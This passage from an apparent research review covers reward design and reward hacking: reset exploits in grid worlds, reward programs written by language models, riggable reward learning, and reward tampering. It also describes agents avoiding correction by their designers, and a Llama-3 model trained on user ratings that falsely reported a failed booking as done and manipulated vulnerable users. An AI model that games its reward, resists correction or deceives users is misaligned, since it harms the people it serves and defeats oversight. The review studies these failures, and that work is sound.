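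| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The CMA-ES reward transferred best among the rewards that used general events, but only 4 of its 20 agents learned to solve KeyCorridor reliably, compared with all 20 trained on the hand-designed reward. On that task, the hand-designed reward counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door, so its designer had built in knowledge of what mattered. The CMA-ES reward counted the first door the agent opened, of any kind. Metoyer suggests that the agent may have earned this reward at an unimportant door before reaching the locked one, but the saved data weren't sufficient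 to confirm this.

Metoyer had predicted that the CMA-ES reward would also beat the random-search reward on both training tasks, but neither test supported this. In the original search, all three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three random-search finalists, but the retest reversed that order. The winning CMA-ES reward fell from 0.692 to 0.596, while the random-search winner rose from 0.610 to 0.632. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to select lucky results, which may explain the fall but does not explain the rise. Metoyer notes that the different seeds may also have mattered.

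### An exploit that was missing from the search

Metoyer next added an action that set all four needs to zero at no cost. Theories of tampering count this as interference with the reward function's input. The action was not available during the search, so selection had no chance to favour rewards that would resist it. Pressing it on the first step removes the whole starting drive and pays

0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64.

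Because this payoff was positive, Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse. Twenty new agents trained on DoorKey with the reset and twenty without it. All 20 agents without the reset learned to solve the task, but only 4 with it did, and mean learning-curve area was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. Agents trained on the searched reward with the reset also did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, whose mean area was 0.286.

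The reset also removes the guidance that made the reward useful. Once the reset has emptied the needs for picking up, dropping and opening, they never refill, so the agent gets no added reward for those steps towards the goal. This may explain why the added reward stopped helping, but not why it became worse than having none.

Solving the task would have earned more than ignoring it, even under the reward used in training. All the weights are positive, so an agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.64 from its needs, however often it presses the reset. An agent that pressed the reset once and then took a typical shortest route through DoorKey, about 17 steps, would earn about 0.97 more for reaching the goal. The agents with the reset earned slightly more from their needs than the agents without it, 0.637 against 0.592 per episode, but they solved the task far less often and so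 did badly on both the training objective and the intended one.

Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Their policies were still fairly close to random. The reset seems to have stopped them from learning the task, which is a different failure from learning to maximise reward in an unwanted way.

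An earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), found the same pattern with a reward designed by hand. The reward had three needs, each with a weight of 1, so a reset on the first step yielded 0.75. With the reset, 2 of 80 DoorKey runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On an easier version of KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs solved the task with the reset and all 20 did without it. Metoyer examined 200 layouts of each task and found that every one had a solution with a reward above 0.75. Limiting the total reward from an exploit therefore makes it worse than solving the task in the long run, but does not ensure that a learner will find the better policy.

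Nine of the 23 hypotheses in Metoyer's earlier study lacked support. Several concerned *farming*, in which the agent repeatedly drops and picks up the key to collect the reward for relieving a need. One formula failed to predict how often agents would farm. Metoyer also expected less farming if, early in training, agents started in the room with the goal, because they would discover the task reward before the habit formed. But 10 of 20 agents farmed with this help and 9 of 20 without it. Farming did not persist on the second task. Needs that refilled also did not make agents learn faster, so the hand-designed reward seems to have helped because it rewarded each useful step once.

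### Pricing the reset

In the earlier study, Metoyer also charged the agent for each press. The table shows the results of 20 DoorKey runs at each price.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Learning-curve area | Steps spent pressing, near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.042 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.147 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.601 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.816 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 | 0.901 | – |

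A penalty of 0.1 was enough to stop agents from pressing the reset, although the first press earned 0.75. Such a small penalty worked because a press mostly brings forward reward that the agent could have earned by relieving its needs in other ways. In a simplified version of the task, pressing the reset was worth only 0.012 more than solving the task without it, and the best policy stopped pressing once the penalty passed about 0.011. Metoyer had expected agents to keep pressing and fail at a penalty of 0.1. Agents did still learn more slowly than they did without the reset.

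Metoyer did not test adding a penalty to the searched reward. Both studies used small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, and the searched reward was tested with the reset only on DoorKey. A designer also has to know about an exploit before setting a penalty for it.

Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. The drive formula allows rewards that would resist the reset exploit. One such reward has weights of 0 for new views, 0.6 for picking up, −1 for dropping and 0.4 for opening, with needs that never refill. Dropping an object doesn't relieve any need, while one pickup or one opening empties the need for that action. The agent still earns reward for its first pickup and its first door, but a reset on the first step gives a reward of 0.25 × (0.6 − 1 + 0.4) = 0. After the agent has picked up the key, a reset lowers its reward by 0.15. A search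 that included the reset could have favoured such a reward, though nobody has tested how well agents would learn from it.

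## Reward code written and revised by language models

Metoyer's search adjusted twelve numbers in a fixed formula. A language model can write the whole reward function as a program, which lets the search cover almost any rule expressible in code. The result still depends heavily on the method used to choose the best program.

### The loop in Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for most later methods. Their system designs rewards for simulated robots in four steps:

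1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. Each program that runs trains its own policy from scratch with PPO.
3. A fitness function F, which comes with the task, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the program with the highest-scoring policy and a summary of how its training went, and writes 16 new programs based on it.

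Each run of Eureka tries 80 programs over five iterations, and Ma and colleagues made five runs for each task. The summary lists F and the value of every reward component at intervals during training. From these values, GPT-4 can detect, for example, that a robot has learned to reach an object but not to lift it. When the summary contained only F, average scores on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

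Eureka selects reward programs using only F, the task's fitness function. On 20 of its 29 tasks, all involving two robot hands, F records only success or failure. Measured by F, Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the 29 tasks. Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few that correlated negatively still performed much better.

Selecting on F guarantees little about the code itself. One program printed in the paper, for a hand that turns an object, includes a term labelled as a penalty on rotation speed v. When v exceeds 0.5, the program subtracts

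0.2 · exp(−5(v − 0.5)).

The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5, so it nearly disappears as the object spins faster. A person can find this mistake by reading the program, which would be much harder with a neural reward model. The search would remove the mistake only if the mistake lowered F.

### Selecting without the benchmark score

Eureka needs F throughout the search. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good fitness measure could arguably write a good reward just as easily. That seems too strong for tasks with a clear end state, where recognising success is often easier than guiding a robot toward it. On 12 tabletop tasks, agents trained directly on a success signal succeeded 17% of the time, while those trained with Eureka's reward programs succeeded 87% of the time. The objection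 is stronger for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to define.

REvolve uses people's preferences to measure the fitness of reward programs. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 programs by changing one component of an earlier program or combining components from two. Ten people each compare 20 pairs of videos of the resulting policies, and REvolve turns their choices into scores using Elo ratings, as in chess. They also mark what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 uses this feedback in later revisions.

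Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators for the final comparison, which makes it a fairer test. On driving, walking and hand-manipulation tasks, REvolve's policies rated 46 to 72 points above those from the same search with a handwritten fitness function and automatic feedback. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 57% to 60% of comparisons. The experiment used only two random seeds and doesn't separate the effect of human selection from that of human comments.

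In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) revise reward code using feedback from a vision-language model (VLM), which can interpret images as well as text. Their method, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks. The VLM, GPT-5, watches each policy, scores it from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward program with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

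In one task, a humanoid robot had to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka found a policy that threw the package there. Under an early RDA policy, the robot succeeded every time by leaning its torso on the package, but GPT-5 detected little contact from its hands. The next program multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact of whichever hand touched the package less, so the robot got no reward for forward motion unless both hands touched the package. On a separate 0-to-1 rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction, RDA rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, while Eureka scored 0.28.

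Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this rating and Eureka averaged 0.47, though RDA's task success was slightly lower. The ratings came from GPT-4.1, a different model from the one that guided the search. This was a sensible precaution, but the two models may miss the same faults.

### Few design choices clearly help

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods in a common framework. It compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. All but one had the same training budget, and the exception trains far fewer policies. REvolve did best overall, although in this comparison it used benchmark measures for selection instead of human preferences. Only RDA did better than REvolve on the humanoid tasks in HumanoidBench, and RDA's results there were inconsistent. Otherwise, no method consistently beat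 the others.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
- using task success as the fitness measure
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward

Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations that combined a few simple choices, and called the best one ERA-U. They then made ERA-S by changing one setting, so that candidates were ranked by the benchmark's measure instead of a VLM's ratings. ERA-S ranked first overall by benchmark score, and ERA-U ranked second. This is direct evidence that access to the benchmark's measure helps a search do well on the benchmark. It is weaker evidence of better behaviour, because that measure may be wrong.

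### High scores for unnatural behaviour

To examine this, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips on whether the policy had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. Their ratings agreed well on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54).

The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta-World contains simple robot-arm tasks, Gym MuJoCo mostly tests movement, and Assistax simulates a robot caring for a patient.

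| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scored policies more highly than the raters did. Its *reference reward*, the reward function supplied with the benchmark, is based on forward speed and posture, which should be upright when walking and low when crawling. Of 67 learned policies on these tasks, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned a comparable reward. The fault therefore lies in the reference reward and does not depend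 on reinforcement learning finding strange movements.

On Assistax, the raters' scores were higher than the benchmark's. The robot's arm would reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place. Video can also hide harm. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward even though it once pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

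A VLM judging from the same video has the same difficulty. Its ratings were furthest from the benchmark scores for high-scoring policies, where the average gap was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The paper warns that the VLM judge may therefore become less useful as policies improve. However, some high benchmark scores were undeserved, so part of that gap may come from mistakes in the benchmark.

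The study was small, and its HumanoidBench clips cover only two tasks. More raters would help settle what counts as natural on the robot-arm tasks, but would probably not change the result on HumanoidBench, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

### From a flawed program to a flawed measure

Searching over reward programs removes many ordinary mistakes. If a program rewards a robot for hovering near a button without pressing it, the policy trained on it fails the task, and the program loses to a better one. But the search moves the weak point from the reward program to F, the measure that selects among programs. If F counts only whether a package arrives, a program that teaches a robot to throw the package can win.

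A larger search is more likely to find such a weakness. Suppose one program in 50 leads to a policy that gets the top score in an unwanted way. Among 80 independent programs, the chance that at least one does this is 80%. Later programs are not independent, because the language model revises the current winner and may carry its exploit into the next generation.

A reasonable counterargument is that the policy never trains on F directly, and choosing the best of 80 programs puts much less pressure on F than millions of training steps would. If only one program in 10,000 leads to an exploit, 80 independent programs have a 0.8% chance of including one. The danger therefore depends on how easily ordinary training finds behaviour that scores well on F without doing the task. This is a concern for HumanoidBench, where even crude scripted movements score well.

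*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) screens reward programs for robot navigation with simple rules and small datasets, then with short trials, before training full policies. This saves a lot of computation, but the early tests are another possible weak point because a good program that does badly on them never reaches the later tests.

Adding a force limit to F would rule out the scratching policy, and adding contact requirements would rule out throwing the package. Designers still have to anticipate such problems or discover them by inspecting the results, as with the reset action that was missing from Metoyer's search over drives.

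### Revising the reward without retraining from scratch

Training a new policy for every program wastes what earlier policies learned. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, instead start each new policy from a mixture of the previous best policy's weights and random ones:

θ = α · θ_best + (1 − α) · θ_random.

ROSKA keeps requesting reward programs until one beats the previous best on a fixed task reward. It uses short training runs to help choose α. A higher α preserves more of the old skill but leaves less room to learn under the new reward. *LaRes*, from 2025, gives each program its own agent but pools the agents' experience. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the system rescores this experience under every program and restarts agents with less successful programs from the best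 agent.

A program in such a loop only has to improve the current policy. Once a robot can stand, a program that no longer rewards standing could be selected, even though a new robot trained on it might never learn to stand. Huang, Chang and colleagues accept this dependence on the current policy, arguing that a reward need not work for every stage of learning. The dependence does little harm if engineers keep only the final policy, but it matters if they reuse the program. They could check whether the final program works for new agents by training some on it from random weights. The main claims of ROSKA and LaRes concern task performance and efficiency, and do not include such a test.

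Work on learned reward models gives mixed results. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternated between updating a reward model on a real robot's latest attempts and training the policy. Performance improved over successive rounds, and the comparison with a fixed reward model used equal amounts of data and training. This supports updating the reward, but policy performance alone does not show whether the reward model's judgements drifted.

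*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) studied drift directly in a language model that learned to both write and judge code using the same added set of weights. The model improved on the training problems, but the gains did not carry over to unseen ones, a failure that the training results alone would have hidden. Its outputs also became steadily shorter.

RDA can change the selection measure as well as the reward. After each round, its VLM may rewrite the subtasks that it will use to score the next policies. If it made them easier, scores would rise without any improvement in behaviour. In the package task, the revision made the hand-contact requirement stricter, and separate ratings of how well the behaviour followed the original instruction also rose. This is good evidence against harmful drift in that task, but one task cannot show that revisions usually improve the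 subtasks.

*InterEvolve* (2026) fixes its criteria before the search begins, so the system cannot make the task easier by rewriting them. For a robot asked to kick a box to a mark, the criteria include staying upright and keeping its hands off the box. The system then revises only the reward program, which steers a controller that has already finished training. However, any requirement missing from the original criteria stays missing throughout the search.

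## Agents that can influence how their objective is learned

A system that rewrites its own grading criteria can make its task easier. Similarly, an agent can influence the goal it learns if its actions affect the people, data or code it learns from. Some of the theory concerns agents that foresee this effect and use it in their plans, but training can also select for such influence in systems that do not plan.

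### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it during the same run. A *learning process* ρ takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). The agent also has a prior ξ over the environments μ it might be in.

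Suppose the agent can ask one of two judges what its goal should be. The strict judge sets a goal on which the agent can score at most 0.3, and the lenient judge sets one on which it can score up to 1.0. The agent already knows what each judge will say, so it learns nothing by asking. If it maximises its score under whatever goal it ends up with, it will ask the lenient judge.

To define the problem, average the reward functions that the agent might hold after a history:

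e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

The process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history, the expected final value of e(h) is the same for every policy, and *riggable* otherwise. Here e(h) is the strict goal after one choice and the lenient goal after the other, so the agent can rig the process.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stronger condition. There must be a rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and every complete history

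P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The environment then determines the goal, and the agent's history only helps it infer which environment it is in. Suppose each goal has a 50% chance of being the right one, and the judges can only give evidence about which one it is. Careful work scores 0.3 on the strict goal and 0.4 on the lenient one, while a quick summary scores 0 and 1.0. With no evidence, the agent's best choice is the summary, which scores 0.5 on average. A judge who always names the lenient goal leaves that average unchanged, because the answer carries no information. A judge who always names the right goal raises the average to 0.65, so the agent now prefers that judge.

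Armstrong and colleagues prove their results for runs of fixed length with finitely many actions and observations. They say a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if, from some history, another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the learning process could produce.

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- If ρ is unriggable for ξ, there is a process ρ′ that is uninfluenceable for some prior ξ′, possibly over a larger set of environments. The two priors predict the same observations, and the two processes give the same e(h) after every complete history.
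- If ρ is unriggable, a policy that maximises expected reward under ρ never sacrifices reward with certainty.
- ρ is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions, of a kind that preserves weighted averages, gives a process whose optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

To see such a sacrifice in the example of the judges, suppose that consulting the lenient judge lowers the agent's score by 0.2 under either goal. The agent still consults it, because 0.8 is more than 0.3. If it had asked the strict judge and then written the same summary, it would have scored 0.2 higher on both goals, so it gives up 0.2 only to change which goal counts.

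The second result is only a partial converse of the first, and it does not guarantee good behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Optimal behaviour depends only on e(h), so reversing the reward is also optimal under the uninfluenceable counterpart that the theorem supplies.

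The experiments use a small grid in which a child can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks and stays evenly divided between the two careers if it asks neither. The right career is the one the mother would name.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Value by its own goal | Value by the right goal | Counterfactual agent |
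|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent walks to the mother to ask a question even though her answer was never in doubt, because its goal changes only when it asks. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would lower its reward. The third process is unriggable but still influenceable, and the agent follows the wrong parent whenever the parents disagree.

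The theorems describe an agent that knows all the probabilities and picks the best policy. The agents in the grid learned the same behaviour through Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. So an agent can learn to rig its goal without foresight if training scores it by the rigged goal.

The counterfactual agent pursues the goal that the process would have produced under a fixed default policy, which here is walking straight to the mother. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance,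 because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

### Tampering, and the need for correction

An agent might also interfere with how its reward is computed. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function, by editing its code or manipulating the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the function's input, such as a camera image. They use causal diagrams to look for paths from an action, through the thing tampered with, to the reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no reason to tamper for the sake of reward, and if there is, it may have one.

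In one example, a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function gives 1 point per rock and deducts 1 per diamond. The robot can visit the user to have the function corrected, or use other squares to flip the sign of either reward. An ordinary reward maximiser makes both signs positive and delivers both rocks and diamonds.

A remedy that goes back to Schmidhuber is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. With φ_t for the function's parameters at time t and s_t for the state of the world, an agent choosing at time k would maximise

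Σ_t R(s_t; φ_k) instead of Σ_t R(s_t; φ_t),

summing over future steps. Rewriting the function would no longer raise the robot's score directly.

But this remedy can make an agent resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken goal. The robot's present function subtracts a point for every diamond, so if the robot foresees that visiting the user would make it deliver diamonds later, it stays away and keeps gathering rocks.

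One solution from Everitt and colleagues is for the agent to plan as if it would keep its present reward function for the whole run, even though the function may change. The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid the user, and in the example it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores states of the world, not its own future parameters. The drawback is that the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidental damage.

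Uninfluenceable learning offers another answer to the objection. The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it, so a robot that trusts the user goes there as soon as it can. However, designers have to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent might also interrogate people forcefully to get more evidence. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two approaches in an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will change its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace that process, and the agent has no reason to stop them. This seems the best of the proposals in theory, but the argument is about optimal agents and relies on assumptions that real systems may only partly satisfy.

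Tampering with inputs needs a separate remedy, such as basing the reward on the robot's beliefs about the world instead of on its camera image. If the robot tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera, a reward based on the image goes up, but one based on beliefs need not, because a robot that predicts its observations well has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. This remedy works only if the reward is computed correctly from those beliefs, which is hard if they are the internal numbers of a neural network. Metoyer's reset action also interfered with the reward's inputs, but in that case most agents failed to learn the task, which a theory of optimal agents would not predict.

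### Selection for influence without planning

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls the incentive to drive readers away *hidden* if the recommender would not act on it more often than chance, however long it trained. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, so that the learner starts to act on it, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

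In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If the learner couldn't influence the numbers, its best prediction would be zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number removes the random variation in the second at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting just above 0.5 for the first and zero for the second lowers it to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy, because each update responds only to the current error and pulls the first prediction back toward zero.

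Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning that trains many learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly changes every learner's training settings. Learners that happened to make their own future data easier had lower errors, so the method copied them. With large populations, learners often made their future data easier, although each one still trained only on its present error.

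The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. An agent trained only for immediate reward should defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation, even when it selected agents after every step. A cooperating agent had probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tended to score well at selection. In three of five runs, plain Q-learning with no outer loop also cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, because it picked up the correlation between successive moves. Giving future reward no weight in training therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will act short-sightedly.

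One remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from the change it made. In both tests this reduced the behaviour to near its ordinary level, except in some cases with small populations. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where readers grew more interested in whatever topic they saw and stayed longer if they liked it. Population-based training made the service's recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Some drift was built into the simulation, so only the increase under population-based training counts as evidence. Evolutionary searches over reward functions also select on the results of whole training runs and could reveal incentives in the same way, though these experiments did not test them.

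### When the system changes what people want

The theory of uninfluenceable learning assumes that some fact determines which goal is right. There may be no such fact if the goal is to satisfy a person whose preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the person's state of mind as a variable that the system's actions can change and that determines how the person scores each action.

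In their main example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. Three exposures total +100 by his ratings at the time, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The best policy depends on which of Bob's preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Expose him, if there are at least three steps |
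| Those he has at the end | Expose him, even if there is only one step |
| Those he has at the start | Leave him alone, or keep exposing him if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| All those he could come to have | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow the first rule, since they count clicks as they happen. They compare RLHF to the second, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. The third rule can entrench a preference that the person would later have dropped, and it can also make someone miserable. In one example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, and the assistant pushes him into a life that he then rates at −10 per step.

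The last rule allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. This is safe but may permit almost no useful action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each risks unwanted influence or excessive caution. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, much like the goal in the unopened envelope. A system following it would not help people improve their preferences beyond what they would have been anyway, and it would still push Derek into poetry.

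They also prove that a long horizon can make influencing the person optimal. The result applies to finite models with deterministic transitions and two reward functions, where the switch from the first function to the second cannot be undone. Each step is judged by the preferences the person holds at that time. If some policy gets more reward per step in the long run after the switch than any policy can get without it, then every optimal policy influences the person when the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon does not always help. Clickbait attracts readers immediately but loses their trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

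These results are about optimal policies, so they apply to a planner and to any training method that can find the same policy by trial and error. Whether current training methods can do this is an empirical question.

### Training on ratings from users who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users rated its replies. They then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each reply, as thumbs-up buttons provide, rather than a comparison between two replies. The conversations covered 28 kinds of scenario, with about 128,000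 different openings.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for it.
- After a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about a risky act such as trying a drug, it left out the drawbacks, which made them likelier to go ahead.
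- In political conversations, it agreed with extreme views.

Only the third case closely matches the theory of influence, because the model's first message affected what the user did, which affected the user's later ratings. In the therapy and political conversations, the users already had the preferences that the model exploited. The simulation assumed that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

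For the therapy conversations, they also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even at 2%, the model learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. To see why such a small minority can be enough, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement at 1 and good advice at 0.5, while everyone else rates them at 0 and 0.8. Good advice for everyone averages 0.794, and encouragement for everyone averages 0.02. Encouraging only the vulnerable users averages 0.804. The gain is tiny, but the other 98% of users never see the bad replies, so their ratings don't offset it. In the experiment, the users' background descriptions implied that they were either gullible and dependent or independent-minded, and the clues in real conversations may be weaker.

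Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, and both did less than they had hoped. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, yet it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using language models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

The study's main weakness is that no real person gave a rating. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators on factual and coding questions. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, some months later, suggests that real thumbs-up ratings can also push a model toward flattery, but it doesn't suggest that the model will single out vulnerable users.

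A model can learn this behavior without intending to manipulate anyone. KTO makes replies more likely if they resemble ones that earned good ratings, and the first harmful replies came from random sampling. When the trained models wrote out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad, some passages were consistent with deliberate strategy, but the most noticeable pattern was reasoning distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. The training had not used written reasoning. An agent designed to ignore future changes to its reward function would have no reason to plan such manipulation, but it could still learn it if training rewarded replies based on ratings from the people those replies had misled.

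## How drift is detected

Engineers can check for drift by saving old versions of the policy and the learned objective, then scoring the old and new policies' answers with both the old and new objectives. They also need an outside measure, such as ratings by people who took no part in the training. The table shows this check for the careful, ordinary and padded answers used earlier, whose true values are 9, 6 and 3, assuming the outside measure is accurate. Each arrow runs from the old policy to the new one.

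| Pattern | Careful / ordinary / padded answers (%) | Old objective | New objective | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 25 / 70 / 5 → 70 / 25 / 5 | 6.0 → 7.35 | 5.95 → 7.75 | 6.6 → 7.95 |
| Exploitation of a fixed objective | 25 / 70 / 5 → 10 / 0 / 90 | 6.0 → 9.8 | Same as old | 6.6 → 3.6 |
| Drift | 25 / 70 / 5 → 5 / 95 / 0 | 6.6 → 6.15 | 7.95 → 8.85 | 6.6 → 6.15 |
| Ambiguous | 70 / 15 / 15 → 55 / 45 / 0 | 7.85 → 6.65 | 6.0 → 7.35 | 7.65 → 7.65 |

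Only the change within a cell matters, because the overall level of a learned score is arbitrary. In the ambiguous case, the old objective overvalued padding and the new one overvalues ordinary answers. The new policy has stopped padding but also gives fewer careful answers, and the two effects cancel. An engineer who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether refitting had repaired or damaged the objective, and would have to read the answers.

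Without the last column, exploitation looks the same as improvement, and drift looks the same as a successful repair, because repairing the objective also raises the new score and lowers the old one.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this problem is general. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and a monitor with access to everything that training produces, including prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients. If a different set of the accepted answers were correct, the verdicts would be the same, so training would run the same way and leave the same record. An alarm that goes off in 90% of runs with hacking must therefore also go off in 90% of otherwise identical runs in which every accepted answer is right.

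The proof allows any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong, even an absurd one. In practice, engineers know that a string of incoherent tokens is not a solution, but that knowledge comes from outside training. Warning signs inside training can be useful only if earlier checks have linked them to bad answers.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Accepted answers that are correct then fall from 45% of all answers to 42%. Auditing 100 accepted answers at each stage would almost certainly reveal the rise in wrong ones, but the audit would need about 440 at each stage for the three-point fall in correct ones to be twice its standard error.

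### Held-out judges and verifiers

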